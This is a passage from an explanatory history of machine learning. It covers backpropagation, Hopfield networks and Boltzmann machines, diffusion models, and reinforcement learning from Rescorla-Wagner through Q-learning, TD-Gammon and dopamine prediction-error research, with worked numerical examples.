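Rumelhart and colleagues described the method in a chapter that they released as a report in September 1985 and then published in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, their group's two-volume book of 1986. They used the chapter's examples to answer Minsky and Papert directly. A network with one hidden unit learned XOR after 558 passes through the four cases. A network with four hidden units took 2,825 passes through the sixteen cases to learn to tell whether an odd or even number of its four inputs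 were active. It told the two apart by turning on as many hidden units as there were inactive inputs.

In the report, the team also tested Hinton's worry about local minima. In hundreds of runs on XOR, the network got stuck twice, and the team had met only one other such case among many hundreds of varied problems. This was some of the research Minsky and Papert had asked for on whether their results extended to more layers. The problems were tiny, though, so it remained unclear how the method would do on large ones.

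*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the short paper that made backpropagation famous, appeared in *Nature* in October 1986 and concentrated on what the hidden units learned. In one experiment, a network with two hidden units learned to decide whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle, after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. The weights into each hidden unit were equal and opposite on the two sides of the middle, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancelled to zero. On each side the weights were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other row could cancel.

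The second experiment used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people between them. The researchers expressed the trees as 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer". They trained the network on 100 of these facts to produce the second person when given the first person and the relationship, and it then got the other four right. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs held no information about families, but the six hidden units that encoded a person learned useful features. One mainly separated English from Italian people, another encoded the generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

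Four test facts are weak evidence of generalisation, but the features were easy to understand. Hinton told Mitchell that one of the journal's referees later named the family trees as the example that had won him over. Hinton also called the network a tiny language model, since it predicts the last word of a short statement from the others. (He remembered 112 facts, with eight held back for testing, where the paper has 104 and four, a small reminder of how far to trust forty-year-old recollections.)

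### NETtalk

Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg soon tried backpropagation on a task of practical size. Their network, NETtalk, learned to read English aloud. It took in seven letters at a time and chose the sound of the middle one, which a speech synthesiser then pronounced. The task is hard because the same English letter sounds different in different words.

NETtalk had 18,629 adjustable parameters. Critics told Sejnowski that a network with so many would overfit, memorising its examples without learning anything that carried over to new ones. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained it on a transcript of about a thousand words of a child's speech. It chose the right sound for about 95 per cent of the letters in that transcript and 78 per cent in a new passage from the same child. It overfit somewhat, but far less than the critics had expected. The program appeared on prime-time television and made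 backpropagation known well beyond the laboratories.

In an epilogue to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert described backpropagation as only a particular way to compute a gradient, and doubted that it would work on large problems. They were right that it computes a gradient. Much of the field shared their doubt about scale for two decades, but backpropagation now trains virtually every leading AI system.

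### Who was first, and whose version spread

Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, note that "back-propagation" refers both to a way of calculating gradients and to a procedure that uses them to train a network. Much of the dispute over who invented it comes from confusing the two. The candidates for inventing the calculation are the control theorists, as well as Ostrowski and Linnainmaa. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a survey of methods for computing gradients by program, treats backpropagation as essentially the same as Linnainmaa's backward sweep. Werbos has the best claim to using it to train neural networks.

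Rumelhart and colleagues credited David Parker and Yann LeCun with finding similar methods independently. Parker called his version "learning-logic", and LeCun, then a doctoral student in Paris, published in 1985. But the *Nature* paper has only four references: Rosenblatt, Minsky and Papert, LeCun, and the group's own chapter. It does not cite Werbos, Linnainmaa or the control theorists.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued for years that the field credits the people who made backpropagation popular, although Linnainmaa published its modern form sixteen years before Rumelhart's group. Rumelhart said in *Talking Nets* that he had had "no idea" of Werbos's work. He accepted that several people had discovered the method independently and said that "maybe we should have done better scholarship", but argued that his group had seen what the method could do, while earlier discoverers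 had done little with it. That is unfair to Werbos, who tried hard to interest people in it, but otherwise it fits the record. Hinton has likewise told Mitchell that "we didn't invent it", but that the group showed it could learn representations.

### How much psychology contributed

Psychology gave researchers a reason to look inside the network. It contributed nothing to the mathematics, unless one counts Freud, whose picture Werbos translated into calculus. A chemical engineer has no need to ask what an intermediate value represents, but Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton had spent years on how a mind might represent words and people without anyone programming the representation. The *Nature* experiments were designed to show hidden units doing this.

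Ideas about the brain also hindered backpropagation. Minsky turned Werbos away because neurons were thought to be all-or-nothing, and Hinton's students refused to write the program for the same reason. Widrow recalled that his units in the 1960s had sharp thresholds too, and that nobody then knew to use smooth ones. The method succeeded once people were willing to use an unrealistic neuron. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that the method was "not a plausible model of learning in brains", and McClelland says he never thought of his work as building an AI.

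Someone else would probably have made backpropagation popular before long, since Parker and LeCun had it by 1985 and computers were getting cheaper. The psychologists may have made it popular only a few years sooner. But they supplied the examples that convinced people, and a research group that welcomed the idea.

Rumelhart was an outsider to AI by training, employment and publication. Hinton is harder to classify. He was an insider by training and employment, since he had a doctorate in AI and, from 1982, a post in one of the strongest computer science departments in the world. But he told Galanos that he had never sat an examination in AI or computer science. He also said that in the 1970s, and to some extent the 1980s, "AI" meant symbolic AI, and neural networks were the opposing camp. When neural networks began to succeed, he tried to stop people calling them AI.

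## Hopfield networks, Boltzmann machines and the statistical physicists

While the psychologists in San Diego worked towards backpropagation, physicists also helped revive neural networks. In 1982 John Hopfield, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), published a network that stores patterns and can restore one from a damaged copy. Hinton and Sejnowski built the Boltzmann machine on it, and many physicists followed Hopfield into the subject during the 1980s.

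### Hopfield's career

Hopfield is the son of two physicists, according to Swarthmore College's *Creator of Worlds*. In his 1958 doctoral thesis at Cornell University, he worked out how light mixes with electronic excitations inside a crystal. In 1969 he shared a major prize in solid-state physics, but by then he felt the field had no problems left that suited his talents, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI*. He turned to biological molecules, and in 1974 he explained why cells copy DNA so accurately. The chemical fit between matching bases alone would allow about one error in 10,000, but the real rate is about one in 100 million because cells use energy to check the copy.

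Hopfield moved into neuroscience by accident. Francis Schmitt, who ran a neuroscience research programme, wanted a physicist in it and got Hopfield's name from the physicist John Wheeler. In 1980 Hopfield left Princeton University for Caltech, partly for its computers, and became a professor of chemistry and biology.

In *Moving boundaries*, Bialek (2024) recalls asking Hopfield how he had decided to change fields. Hopfield replied that he hadn't, saying "I kept doing the same things and the fields moved past me." This is only half true, because his subject changed several times while his method stayed the same. He replaced something complicated with a very simple model and tested it against measurements. In a 2014 essay, excerpted in Laussy's *Hopfield14a*, he recalled that he had strayed too far for any physics department to try to recruit him, while the molecular biologists who hired him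 thought of him only as a physicist. The American Physical Society later made him its president.

Hopfield was an outsider to AI by training, employment and publication, and he did not set out to change it. He told Clavin, in *The Roots of Neural Networks*, "I was hoping the networks would tell us how the brain works."

### How the network restores a pattern

A computer finds an item in memory by its address, but people can often recall a whole song from one line. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) uses the example of a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. A good memory should produce the full reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", and even from the misspelt "Vannier, (1941)".

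In a Hopfield network, every unit connects to every other, and the weight between two units is the same in both directions. Each unit is either on (+1) or off (−1). The units update one at a time in random order. To update a unit, the network multiplies each other unit's value by the weight connecting them and adds up the results, then sets the unit to +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The network stops when no update would change any unit, and its final state is the answer.

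To store a pattern, a Hopfield network multiplies the values of each pair of units in the pattern and adds the product to the weight between them. The product is +1 if the values agree and −1 if they differ. A second pattern adds its own products to the same weights.

The following network of eight units stores two patterns, A and B. It starts from a copy of A in which unit 1 has the wrong value.

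| Unit | Pattern A | Pattern B | Weight to unit 1 | Damaged copy of A | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | −1 | – |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 7 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |

The sum for unit 1 is 6, so it switches to +1, which restores A. The sums for the other seven units already have the same signs as their values, so none of them switches, whatever order the units are updated in.

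Hopfield showed that such a network always settles by giving each state an energy. The energy is found by multiplying the weight between each pair of units by the two units' values, adding up the results for all pairs, and reversing the sign:

E = −Σ w_ij s_i s_j

The damaged copy has an energy of −12 and pattern A has −24. When a unit switches, the energy changes by twice its old value times its sum, here 2 × (−1) × 6 = −12. A unit switches only when its value and its sum have opposite signs, so every switch lowers the energy. The network has a limited number of states, so the switching must eventually stop. This argument requires symmetric weights.

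Stored patterns are low points of the energy, and the network slides into one nearby. If units 1 and 3 are both wrong, the state is as close to the mirror image of B as it is to A, and the network ends in one or the other depending on which unit goes first. (The mirror image of a stored pattern, with every value reversed, is always a low point too.)

Hopfield simulated a network of 30 units with five stored patterns. When he started the network in a random state, it ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image about 85 per cent of the time, and in a stable state with no obvious meaning about 10 per cent of the time. When the starting state differed from the nearest stored pattern in five units or fewer, the network reached that pattern more than 90 per cent of the time.

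### What was already known

Other people had worked out most of the parts of Hopfield's network. Its storage rule is a version of the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that connections between nerve cells strengthen when the cells are active together. Leon Cooper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the theory of superconductivity, presented a rule of this kind at a 1973 symposium on the collective properties of physical systems. Hopfield gave a talk on haemoglobin at the same meeting, and he credited Cooper for the rule in his 1982 paper. He also cited Hinton's doctoral supervisor, Longuet-Higgins, for similar memory models from the 1960s.

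According to Sompolinsky's *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks* (1988), the physicist William Little was the first to point out the analogy between neural networks and magnets, in 1974. The units in Little's network all updated at the same time. Shun-ichi Amari, a Japanese mathematical engineer, also analysed networks of this kind in the 1970s, and Hopfield cites two of his papers.

Hopfield's main addition was symmetric weights, which gave him the energy function. Bialek describes this as making progress by taking a step backward, since real nerve cells often connect in one direction only. Hopfield's threshold units also improved on the linear units in some earlier models. A linear network given a blend of two stored inputs produces a meaningless blend of two outputs, while a Hopfield network usually settles on one of the two.

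Hopfield knew that symmetric weights were unrealistic, so he also ran 30-unit networks with random, asymmetric ones. Most of these still settled, and he concluded that symmetry was not essential, but his networks were too small to show this. Sompolinsky reported in 1988 that large networks with randomly asymmetric weights wander chaotically, although they stay near a stored pattern if the asymmetry is weak enough.

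### How many patterns fit

Stored patterns interfere with one another. The pattern nearest to the current state pushes each unit towards the right value, with a force proportional to N, the number of units. The other patterns push in random directions, and their combined force grows only with the square root of the product of N and the number of patterns. The risk of error therefore depends on the number of patterns divided by N.

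Hopfield calculated that when a network of 100 units stored 10 patterns, each unit had a 0.9 per cent chance of being wrong, so all 100 would be right about 40 per cent of the time. In his simulations, the figure was 60 per cent. With 15 patterns, the network still recalled about half with fewer than five errors and lost the rest. He put the storage limit for a network of N units at about 0.15N patterns.

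Physicists could make this exact because they had already studied a similar energy function. In an ordinary magnet, two neighbouring atoms have less energy when they point the same way, so the lowest-energy states are all up and all down. In a spin glass, such as a little iron dissolved in gold, some pairs have less energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways. No arrangement gives every pair its lower energy, and the energy function has a huge number of low points. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick devised a model of such a material, in which every atom affects every other with a random strength. Giorgio Parisi solved it a few years later.

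Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, applied these methods to Hopfield's network in 1985. They assumed that the stored patterns were random and calculated how closely the state in which a very large network settles would match one of them. The match is nearly perfect up to about 0.138 patterns per unit, or about 14 patterns for 100 units. Beyond that, the network settles in states that have almost nothing to do with any stored pattern. Physicists call this abrupt change a phase transition, like the freezing of water, though the threshold is sharp only in very large networks.

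The theory also showed that a network of N units can recall only about N/(2 ln N) patterns perfectly, fewer than it can hold if a small fraction of the units in each recalled pattern may be wrong. For 100 units, the two limits are about 11 and 14 patterns. For a million units, they are about 36,000 and 138,000. Hopfield's simulations could not have shown how this gap widens in larger networks.

Elizabeth Gardner, another physicist, considered every possible set of weights instead of fixing the storage rule, and calculated how many random patterns the best of them could hold. The answer was 2N, or 200 patterns for 100 units, about fourteen times as many as Hopfield's rule allows. A procedure much like Rosenblatt's perceptron rule finds such weights whenever they exist. Unlike Hopfield's rule, it has to go through the patterns many times, so Sompolinsky doubted that it was a good model of learning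 in the brain.

In 2016, when Hopfield was in his eighties, he and Dmitry Krotov found energy functions that raise the capacity far above 2N.

### The Boltzmann machine

Sejnowski had taken his doctorate under Hopfield in 1978. He and Hinton began with Hopfield's energy function and made the units random. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, describe a unit that comes on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)), where z is the sum of its weighted inputs and T acts like a temperature. When z is 1, the unit comes on 98 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.25, 73 per cent at 1 and 56 per cent at 4. At zero temperature it is on whenever z is positive and off whenever z is negative, as in Hopfield's network.

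The randomness lets the network climb out of a shallow low point and find a deeper one. If it runs for long enough, it reaches thermal equilibrium, where the units keep switching but the probability of each state depends only on its energy. At a temperature of 1, a state whose energy is 2 lower than another's is e² (about 7.4) times as likely.

The machine has visible units, which hold the training examples, and also hidden units, whose states the examples do not set. Hidden units are needed for regularities that involve more than two visible units at a time. For example, weights between pairs of visible units cannot enforce a rule that among three units, an even number must be on, for much the same reason that a perceptron cannot compute XOR.

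Learning makes the network, when it runs freely, produce the training examples as often as they occur in the data. It has two phases:

- In the first phase, the visible units are fixed to a training example while the hidden units run to equilibrium. The machine records how often each pair of units is on together, and the average over all the examples is p.
- In the second phase, nothing is fixed and the whole network runs to equilibrium. The machine records the same quantity, p′.

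Each weight then changes by a small constant times p − p′. Raising a weight lowers the energy of every state in which both units it connects are on, so those states become more common. If two units are on together 60 per cent of the time with the data present and 45 per cent without, the weight between them should rise.

This rule can train the hidden units that researchers in the 1960s could not, using information available at each connection. Hinton (2007) points out in *Boltzmann Machines* that the difference between the two measurements contains all the information about the other weights that is needed to update a given weight, so no error signal has to travel backwards.

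Ackley and colleagues tested the machine on the encoder problem. There are two groups of four units, and one unit in each group is on. The machine must learn to make the groups match through two hidden units, so it has to learn a two-digit binary code. It succeeded in all 250 runs. The median run took 110 learning cycles, and the longest took 1,810. With eight units in each group and three hidden units, it found all eight codes in 16 of 20 runs, after a median of 1,570 cycles.

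### Why it was slow

Ackley and colleagues themselves called the method "very slow". In the smallest encoder problem, each learning cycle brought the network to equilibrium 16 times, giving every unit about 20 chances to switch each time. In the median training run, each unit therefore had about 35,000 chances to switch before the network learned a code for four items. Large networks take longer to reach equilibrium, and stopping before they reach it biases the measurements.

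The randomness caused a further difficulty, because p and p′ are estimated from samples. If their true values are 0.60 and 0.58, then with 100 independent samples of each, the typical error in the difference is about 0.07, more than three times the difference itself. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take about 4,800 samples of each, so most of the computing goes into estimating a small difference between two noisy numbers.

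Hinton (1989) notes in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* that the estimates are least noisy for units that are almost always on or almost always off, and that hidden units tend to drift into those states. He compares this to sand on a vibrating sheet of tin, which collects where the sheet moves least, although nothing pushes it there.

By then backpropagation had become the usual way to train networks with hidden units. Hinton still had some hope of running the Boltzmann machine on special hardware, and two engineers were making a chip they expected to run about a million times as fast as a simulation on an ordinary computer of the time. In 2006 a restricted version of the machine, with fewer connections, helped revive deep networks.

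### Why physicists came, and what engineers used

Christof Koch, who joined Caltech's new programme in computation and neural systems in 1986, told Clavin that Hopfield's success "led to a massive influx of physicists into the field". Hopfield had published at a good moment, since Parisi's solution had just given physicists powerful methods that they were looking to apply elsewhere. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (2024) also reports that the problem appealed to them. Physicists usually start with the forces between atoms and work out the low-energy states, whereas Hopfield started with the states he wanted and worked out the forces. Eytan Domany, one of the physicists who joined, says that his colleagues are "versatile, curious, and arrogant—in a positive way", and that everyone is excited about understanding the brain.

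After working on capacity, these physicists studied noisy networks, networks that replay patterns in order, and networks whose patterns have few active units, as in the cortex. They then calculated how many examples a typical network needs to learn a rule, whereas Valiant's theory had given guarantees for the worst case. In 1996 two computer scientists, David Haussler and Michael Kearns, and two researchers trained in physics, Sebastian Seung and Naftali Tishby, combined the two approaches in the journal *Machine Learning*.

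Engineers used little of this directly. A Hopfield network of 100 units needs 4,950 weights to store about 1,400 on-or-off values, which an ordinary chip can store in 1,400 cells. Hopfield and David Tank also applied such networks to planning routes, without lasting success. The spin-glass theorist Marc Mézard wrote in *Nobel Prize 2024* (Europhysics News, 2024) that the Boltzmann machine's slowness limited its practical use. Sompolinsky wrote in 1988 that nobody had yet shown that such networks could compute anything better than conventional computers.

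Physics contributed more by changing people's minds and careers. Carver Mead, a pioneer of chip design at Caltech, told Clavin that Hopfield's paper was the first thing that made people think neural networks might be useful. A Caltech workshop led to the first NeurIPS conference in 1987. That year Hopfield and six colleagues, mostly from Bell Laboratories, wrote a paper on learning in layered networks. Three of them, John Denker, Richard Howard and Lawrence Jackel, co-wrote Yann LeCun's 1989 paper on reading handwritten postcodes, one of the first practical successes of backpropagation.

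Bialek grants that ChatGPT might exist without Hopfield networks or Boltzmann machines, but says that the actual path to it went through them. This is easier to defend than Quanta Magazine's claim that theories of spin glasses would "ultimately spark" today's revolution in AI. Quanta's claim is too strong, since backpropagation does not need Hopfield's energy function and its inventors found it by other routes.

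### Diffusion models

A later idea from physics did become a standard engineering method. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues published *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, which introduced diffusion models. Sohl-Dickstein had a doctorate in biophysics, and his co-author Surya Ganguli had trained as a theoretical physicist. They presented the work at a leading ML conference, so they were insiders by the time it was published.

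A Boltzmann machine has to run until it reaches equilibrium, whereas a diffusion model uses a process that moves towards equilibrium in a fixed number of steps, as ink spreads through water. Each step shrinks every pixel value of a training image slightly and adds a little random noise. If a step multiplies a pixel's value by 0.995 and adds noise with a variance of 0.01, after 1,000 steps a value of 0.8 has shrunk to about 0.005, and almost everything left is noise.

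Reversing the gradual addition of noise would turn noise into an image. When the steps are small enough, each backward step is also a small random change, so a neural network only has to estimate the average change. The network is trained on images to which researchers have added noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Pei (2025), in *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks*, likens this to the Langevin equation, which physicists use to describe a particle pushed about by random collisions.

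The 2015 work produced low-resolution images, and few people took up the method at first. ML researchers made it practical. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel, at the University of California, Berkeley, simplified the training so that the network just predicts the added noise. Their images rivalled the best from other methods. Public image generators such as Stable Diffusion followed in 2022.

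Krotov and his colleagues have since shown that a diffusion model can be described as a kind of modern Hopfield network, Quanta Magazine reports. With enough training data, the energy has so many low points that the network is more likely to settle in a new one than in a stored example. Stable states that matched no stored memory were a fault in Hopfield's network, but a program needs them to make new pictures.

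In 2026 diffusion is still a standard way to generate images and video. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, also uses it. But the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025 instead produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. Most chatbots do not use diffusion to write.

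## Reinforcement learning from animal psychology and control theory

NETtalk used supervised learning, meaning it learned from examples that came with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions to take from rewards, which grade what it did without showing what it should have done. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, compares this to film ratings in Communications of the ACM's *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*. A rating does not show what would have made a film better, so a director who wants higher ratings has to try different films.

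The reinforcement learning methods in use by 1990 combined psychologists' research on how animals learn from reward with control theorists' work on how to calculate the best sequence of decisions. The two subjects had developed separately.

### Surprise in animal learning

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in puzzle boxes with food just outside. A cat would scratch and bite until something it did opened the box. In 1911 Thorndike stated his Law of Effect: an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in a situation if satisfaction closely followed it there, and less likely if discomfort did.

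Ivan Pavlov studied how animals learn to predict events, as when a dog salivates at the sound of a metronome that regularly comes before food. Many psychologists assumed that pairing two events was enough for an animal to link them. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin of McMaster University reported a result called blocking, which this assumption could not explain. An animal first learns that a light predicts food. The light and a tone then appear together, again followed by food, but the animal learns almost nothing about the tone. Kamin proposed that animals learn only from surprising events, and that the food was no surprise after the light.

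Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, psychologists at Yale University, turned this into a formula. They presented it to Kamin and others at McMaster in 1969 and published it in 1972, as Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, recount. Each stimulus has a strength V, which measures how strongly it predicts the outcome. After a trial, the strength of every stimulus that was present changes by

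ΔV = α × (R − total V),

where R is the size of the outcome, the total covers all the stimuli present, and α sets the speed of learning. The table takes R as 1 and α as 0.2, and gives the animal ten trials with the light alone before the tone joins it.

| Trial | Stimuli | Total before | Surprise | Light after | Tone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | Light | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0 |
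| 10 | Light | 0.866 | 0.134 | 0.893 | 0 |
| 11 | Light and tone | 0.893 | 0.107 | 0.914 | 0.021 |
| 12 | Light and tone | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.927 | 0.034 |

The tone's value never rises above 0.054, no matter how many trials follow. If the trials had presented the light and tone together from the start, each would have reached 0.5.

Engineers already had this formula, which is mathematically equivalent to the rule Widrow and Hoff published in 1960 for adjusting a single layer of weights. Psychologists contributed evidence that animals learn in roughly this way.

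The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one moment, so it cannot explain learning that depends on the order of events. For example, one of Pavlov's assistants trained a dog to salivate at a metronome, then repeatedly showed it a black square followed by the metronome, with no food. Within ten trials the dog salivated at the square, because the metronome had become a reward in its own right.

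### Bellman's equation

In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman studied decisions that affect later decisions. He described a problem as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and sometimes bring a reward. When the next state depends only on the present state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. The value of a state, V(s), is the total future reward that the best choices would bring from there. Bellman's equation defines it in terms of the next state, s′:

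V(s) = the largest value, over all actions, of r + γV(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If chance affects what happens next, the equation averages over the possible results.

Suppose an agent walks through three rooms, A, B and C, and receives a reward of 1 on leaving C, where the walk ends. With γ at 0.9, C is worth 1, B is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and A is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Bellman called this method dynamic programming. It is closely related to the control theory behind backpropagation, because the costates engineers used to plan flights are the slopes of this value function.

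Dynamic programming has two serious limits. Its computation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state, so ten variables with ten settings each give ten billion states. It also requires knowing every probability and reward in advance, and an animal in a new environment does not know them.

### Klopf, Barto and Sutton

The two subjects came together through a theory by Harry Klopf, a senior scientist at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Klopf rejected the common view that living things mainly seek equilibrium. He argued that both they and their individual nerve cells seek to maximise something like pleasure. In 1977 the US Air Force began paying the University of Massachusetts Amherst to assess the theory. One of the three professors in charge, William Kilmer, had worked with McCulloch.

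They hired Barto, who had just taken a doctorate in computer science at the University of Michigan, as a postdoctoral researcher. Richard Sutton, who had a first degree in psychology from Stanford, soon joined him as a graduate student in computer science. The grant required only reports, and the professors gave them almost complete freedom. Barto writes that not all of Klopf's theory held up when they examined it. They kept its central point, that maximising reward is a different problem from correcting errors, and compared it with earlier work in psychology and AI.

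In 1983 Barto and two students, Sutton and Charles Anderson, published a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. It received a failure signal only when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track. They adapted the task from 1960s work by Michie, whose chess problem later prompted Quinlan's decision trees. One part of the program, the critic, learned to predict failure. The other, the actor, chose the pushes and learned from changes in the critic's predictions, so it could learn before the pole fell. Few researchers cited the group's work at first.

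### Temporal-difference learning

The critic used temporal-difference learning, which Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, later separated from the problem of choosing actions and analysed by itself. After each step from state s to state s′, the learner updates its estimate of the earlier state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. It has the form of Rescorla and Wagner's surprise, but the target includes the value of the next state, as in Bellman's equation. When γ is 0, the target is only the immediate reward. The learner needs no knowledge of the environment beyond the step it has just taken.

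In the three-room example, with every estimate starting at 0 and α at 0.5, repeated walks give these values:

| Walk | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| After many | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the third walk, for instance, B's new value is 0.225 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225) = 0.45. The estimates approach the values that dynamic programming gives. B becomes valuable because it leads to C, much as Pavlov's black square gained its effect from the metronome.

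Temporal-difference learning adjusts a prediction using a guess about the next state instead of waiting for the actual result. Sutton illustrates the advantage with a board game in which a player reaches a new position, then one that has led to a loss 90 per cent of the time in past games, and then happens to win. A supervised learner that has seen the new position only in this game would rate it as winning. A temporal-difference learner would rate it as bad, which is the better conclusion because it uses what the learner already knows about the second position. Sutton also proved that the method converges on the correct predictions in some special cases.

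### Watkins and Q-learning

An agent cannot use state values to choose an action unless it knows where each action leads. Chris Watkins solved this problem in 1989, and his route to the solution depended a good deal on luck. According to his account on Royal Holloway's web page *Turing Award 2025*, he tried as a graduate student at Cambridge to formalise Piaget's theories of how children's intelligence develops. He failed, left, and took a job with the AI group at Philips's research laboratories in England.

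In 1987 Philips sent Watkins to a machine learning workshop in California, where he interrupted a talk to ask whether the speaker had done any work on animal learning. "Oh that's all been done," the speaker replied. Sutton liked the question and gave Watkins some of his papers during the coffee break, including the one on pole-balancing. Watkins read it over and over on the flight home and felt that some existing theory must explain why the method worked. He found the theory in the Philips library, in a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus.

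Watkins's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), begins with behavioural ecology, where researchers used dynamic programming to calculate how an animal ought to behave. Watkins asked how the animal might learn this from experience. His answer, Q-learning, stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and updates it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (largest Q in s′) − Q(s, a)]

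Suppose that in room B the agent can also stop and collect 0.5. It values stopping at 0.5, going on at 0.3, and leaving C at 0.75. If it always takes the action with the highest value, it will stop every time and never find out that going on is worth 0.9. If it tries going on once, the value of going on rises to 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.75 − 0.3) = 0.49, and the value of leaving C rises to 0.875. After a second try, the agent values going on at 0.64 and prefers it from then on.

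Q-learning therefore needs a way to try actions that look worse. Watkins says reinforcement learning is in this sense only half an algorithm, and controlling exploration is the other half.

Barto happened to be on sabbatical at Watkins's Cambridge college in 1989, commented on a draft, and became his external examiner. Peter Dayan, a graduate student at Edinburgh, noticed a gap in the proof that Q-learning finds the right values, which he and Watkins closed in 1992. DeepMind later used Q-learning to train a deep neural network to play Atari games.

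### Imported or revived

Barto describes the work at Massachusetts as a rediscovery, since AI's founders had tried learning from reward decades earlier. Alan Turing proposed a machine with a "pleasure-pain system" in 1948. Minsky's 1954 thesis covered reinforcement learning, and in 1961 he named the credit-assignment problem of how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it.

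Samuel's checkers program came closest to the later temporal-difference method. It compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier evaluation. Sutton calls this the earliest and best-known use of temporal differences. Samuel seems to have taken the idea from Shannon's proposals for computer chess. Ian Witten, working on adaptive control, published what is now the basic temporal-difference rule in 1977, but Barto and Sutton did not find his paper until 1981.

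Little of this work continued through the 1960s and 1970s, partly because researchers confused it with supervised learning. Rosenblatt and Widrow both wrote about rewards and punishments, but their machines learned from correct answers.

Learning from reward was therefore a revived idea, though psychology supplied it both times. Barto notes that the earliest learning programs drew on the theories of reinforcement that then dominated American psychology. Bellman's mathematics, by contrast, was mostly imported, and it arrived late. Werbos had argued since 1977 for combining it with trial-and-error learning, but other researchers widely adopted Watkins's treatment instead.

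The people are harder to label as insiders or outsiders than the ideas. Klopf was an outsider to AI. Barto was an insider by training and employment, and Sutton became one during the project. Watkins worked in an industrial AI laboratory, but he attended the workshop without a paper of his own, and the theory he needed was in a textbook from another field.

### TD-Gammon

Temporal-difference learning had its first striking success in backgammon. Gerald Tesauro of IBM, who had a doctorate in physics, had already written Neurogammon, a program that learned from recorded expert games by backpropagation and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes its successor, a neural network that estimated each side's chances from a position. The network started with random weights and chose moves for both sides, adjusting the weights after each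 move according to the change in its estimate.

Early games between the random networks could last thousands of moves, against 50 or 60 in normal play. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units and no built-in knowledge of strategy played about as well as Neurogammon. Tesauro then added the hand-designed features that Neurogammon had used, and the new versions beat every earlier program. Against some of the world's best players they did as follows:

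| Version | Games | Points lost overall | Points lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

These are small samples in a game of dice, but experts who analysed the program's moves were also impressed. For thirty years, almost all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a checker to an exposed point. TD-Gammon favoured splitting the two rear checkers instead, and top players switched.

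Tesauro did not expect other games to be as easy as backgammon, where dice expose a program to a wide variety of positions. A program that plays itself at checkers or Go may explore only a narrow range. Some researchers went further and argued that TD-Gammon owed its success mainly to the nature of backgammon and self-play.

### Dopamine and prediction error

Researchers soon applied the theory to animals again. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz had recorded single dopamine-producing nerve cells in monkeys that learned to touch a lever for fruit juice when a light came on. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the recordings with the temporal-difference error.

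Before training, the cells fired a burst when the juice arrived. After several days, they fired at the light and not at the juice. If no juice came, their firing rate dropped below normal at the moment the juice was due.

Once the estimates for the three rooms are learned, the errors follow the same pattern if the light stands for arriving in A and the juice for the reward after C. The light comes without warning, so the estimate before it is 0 and the error when it comes is 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73. The error is 0 at each later step, including the reward. If the reward does not come, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

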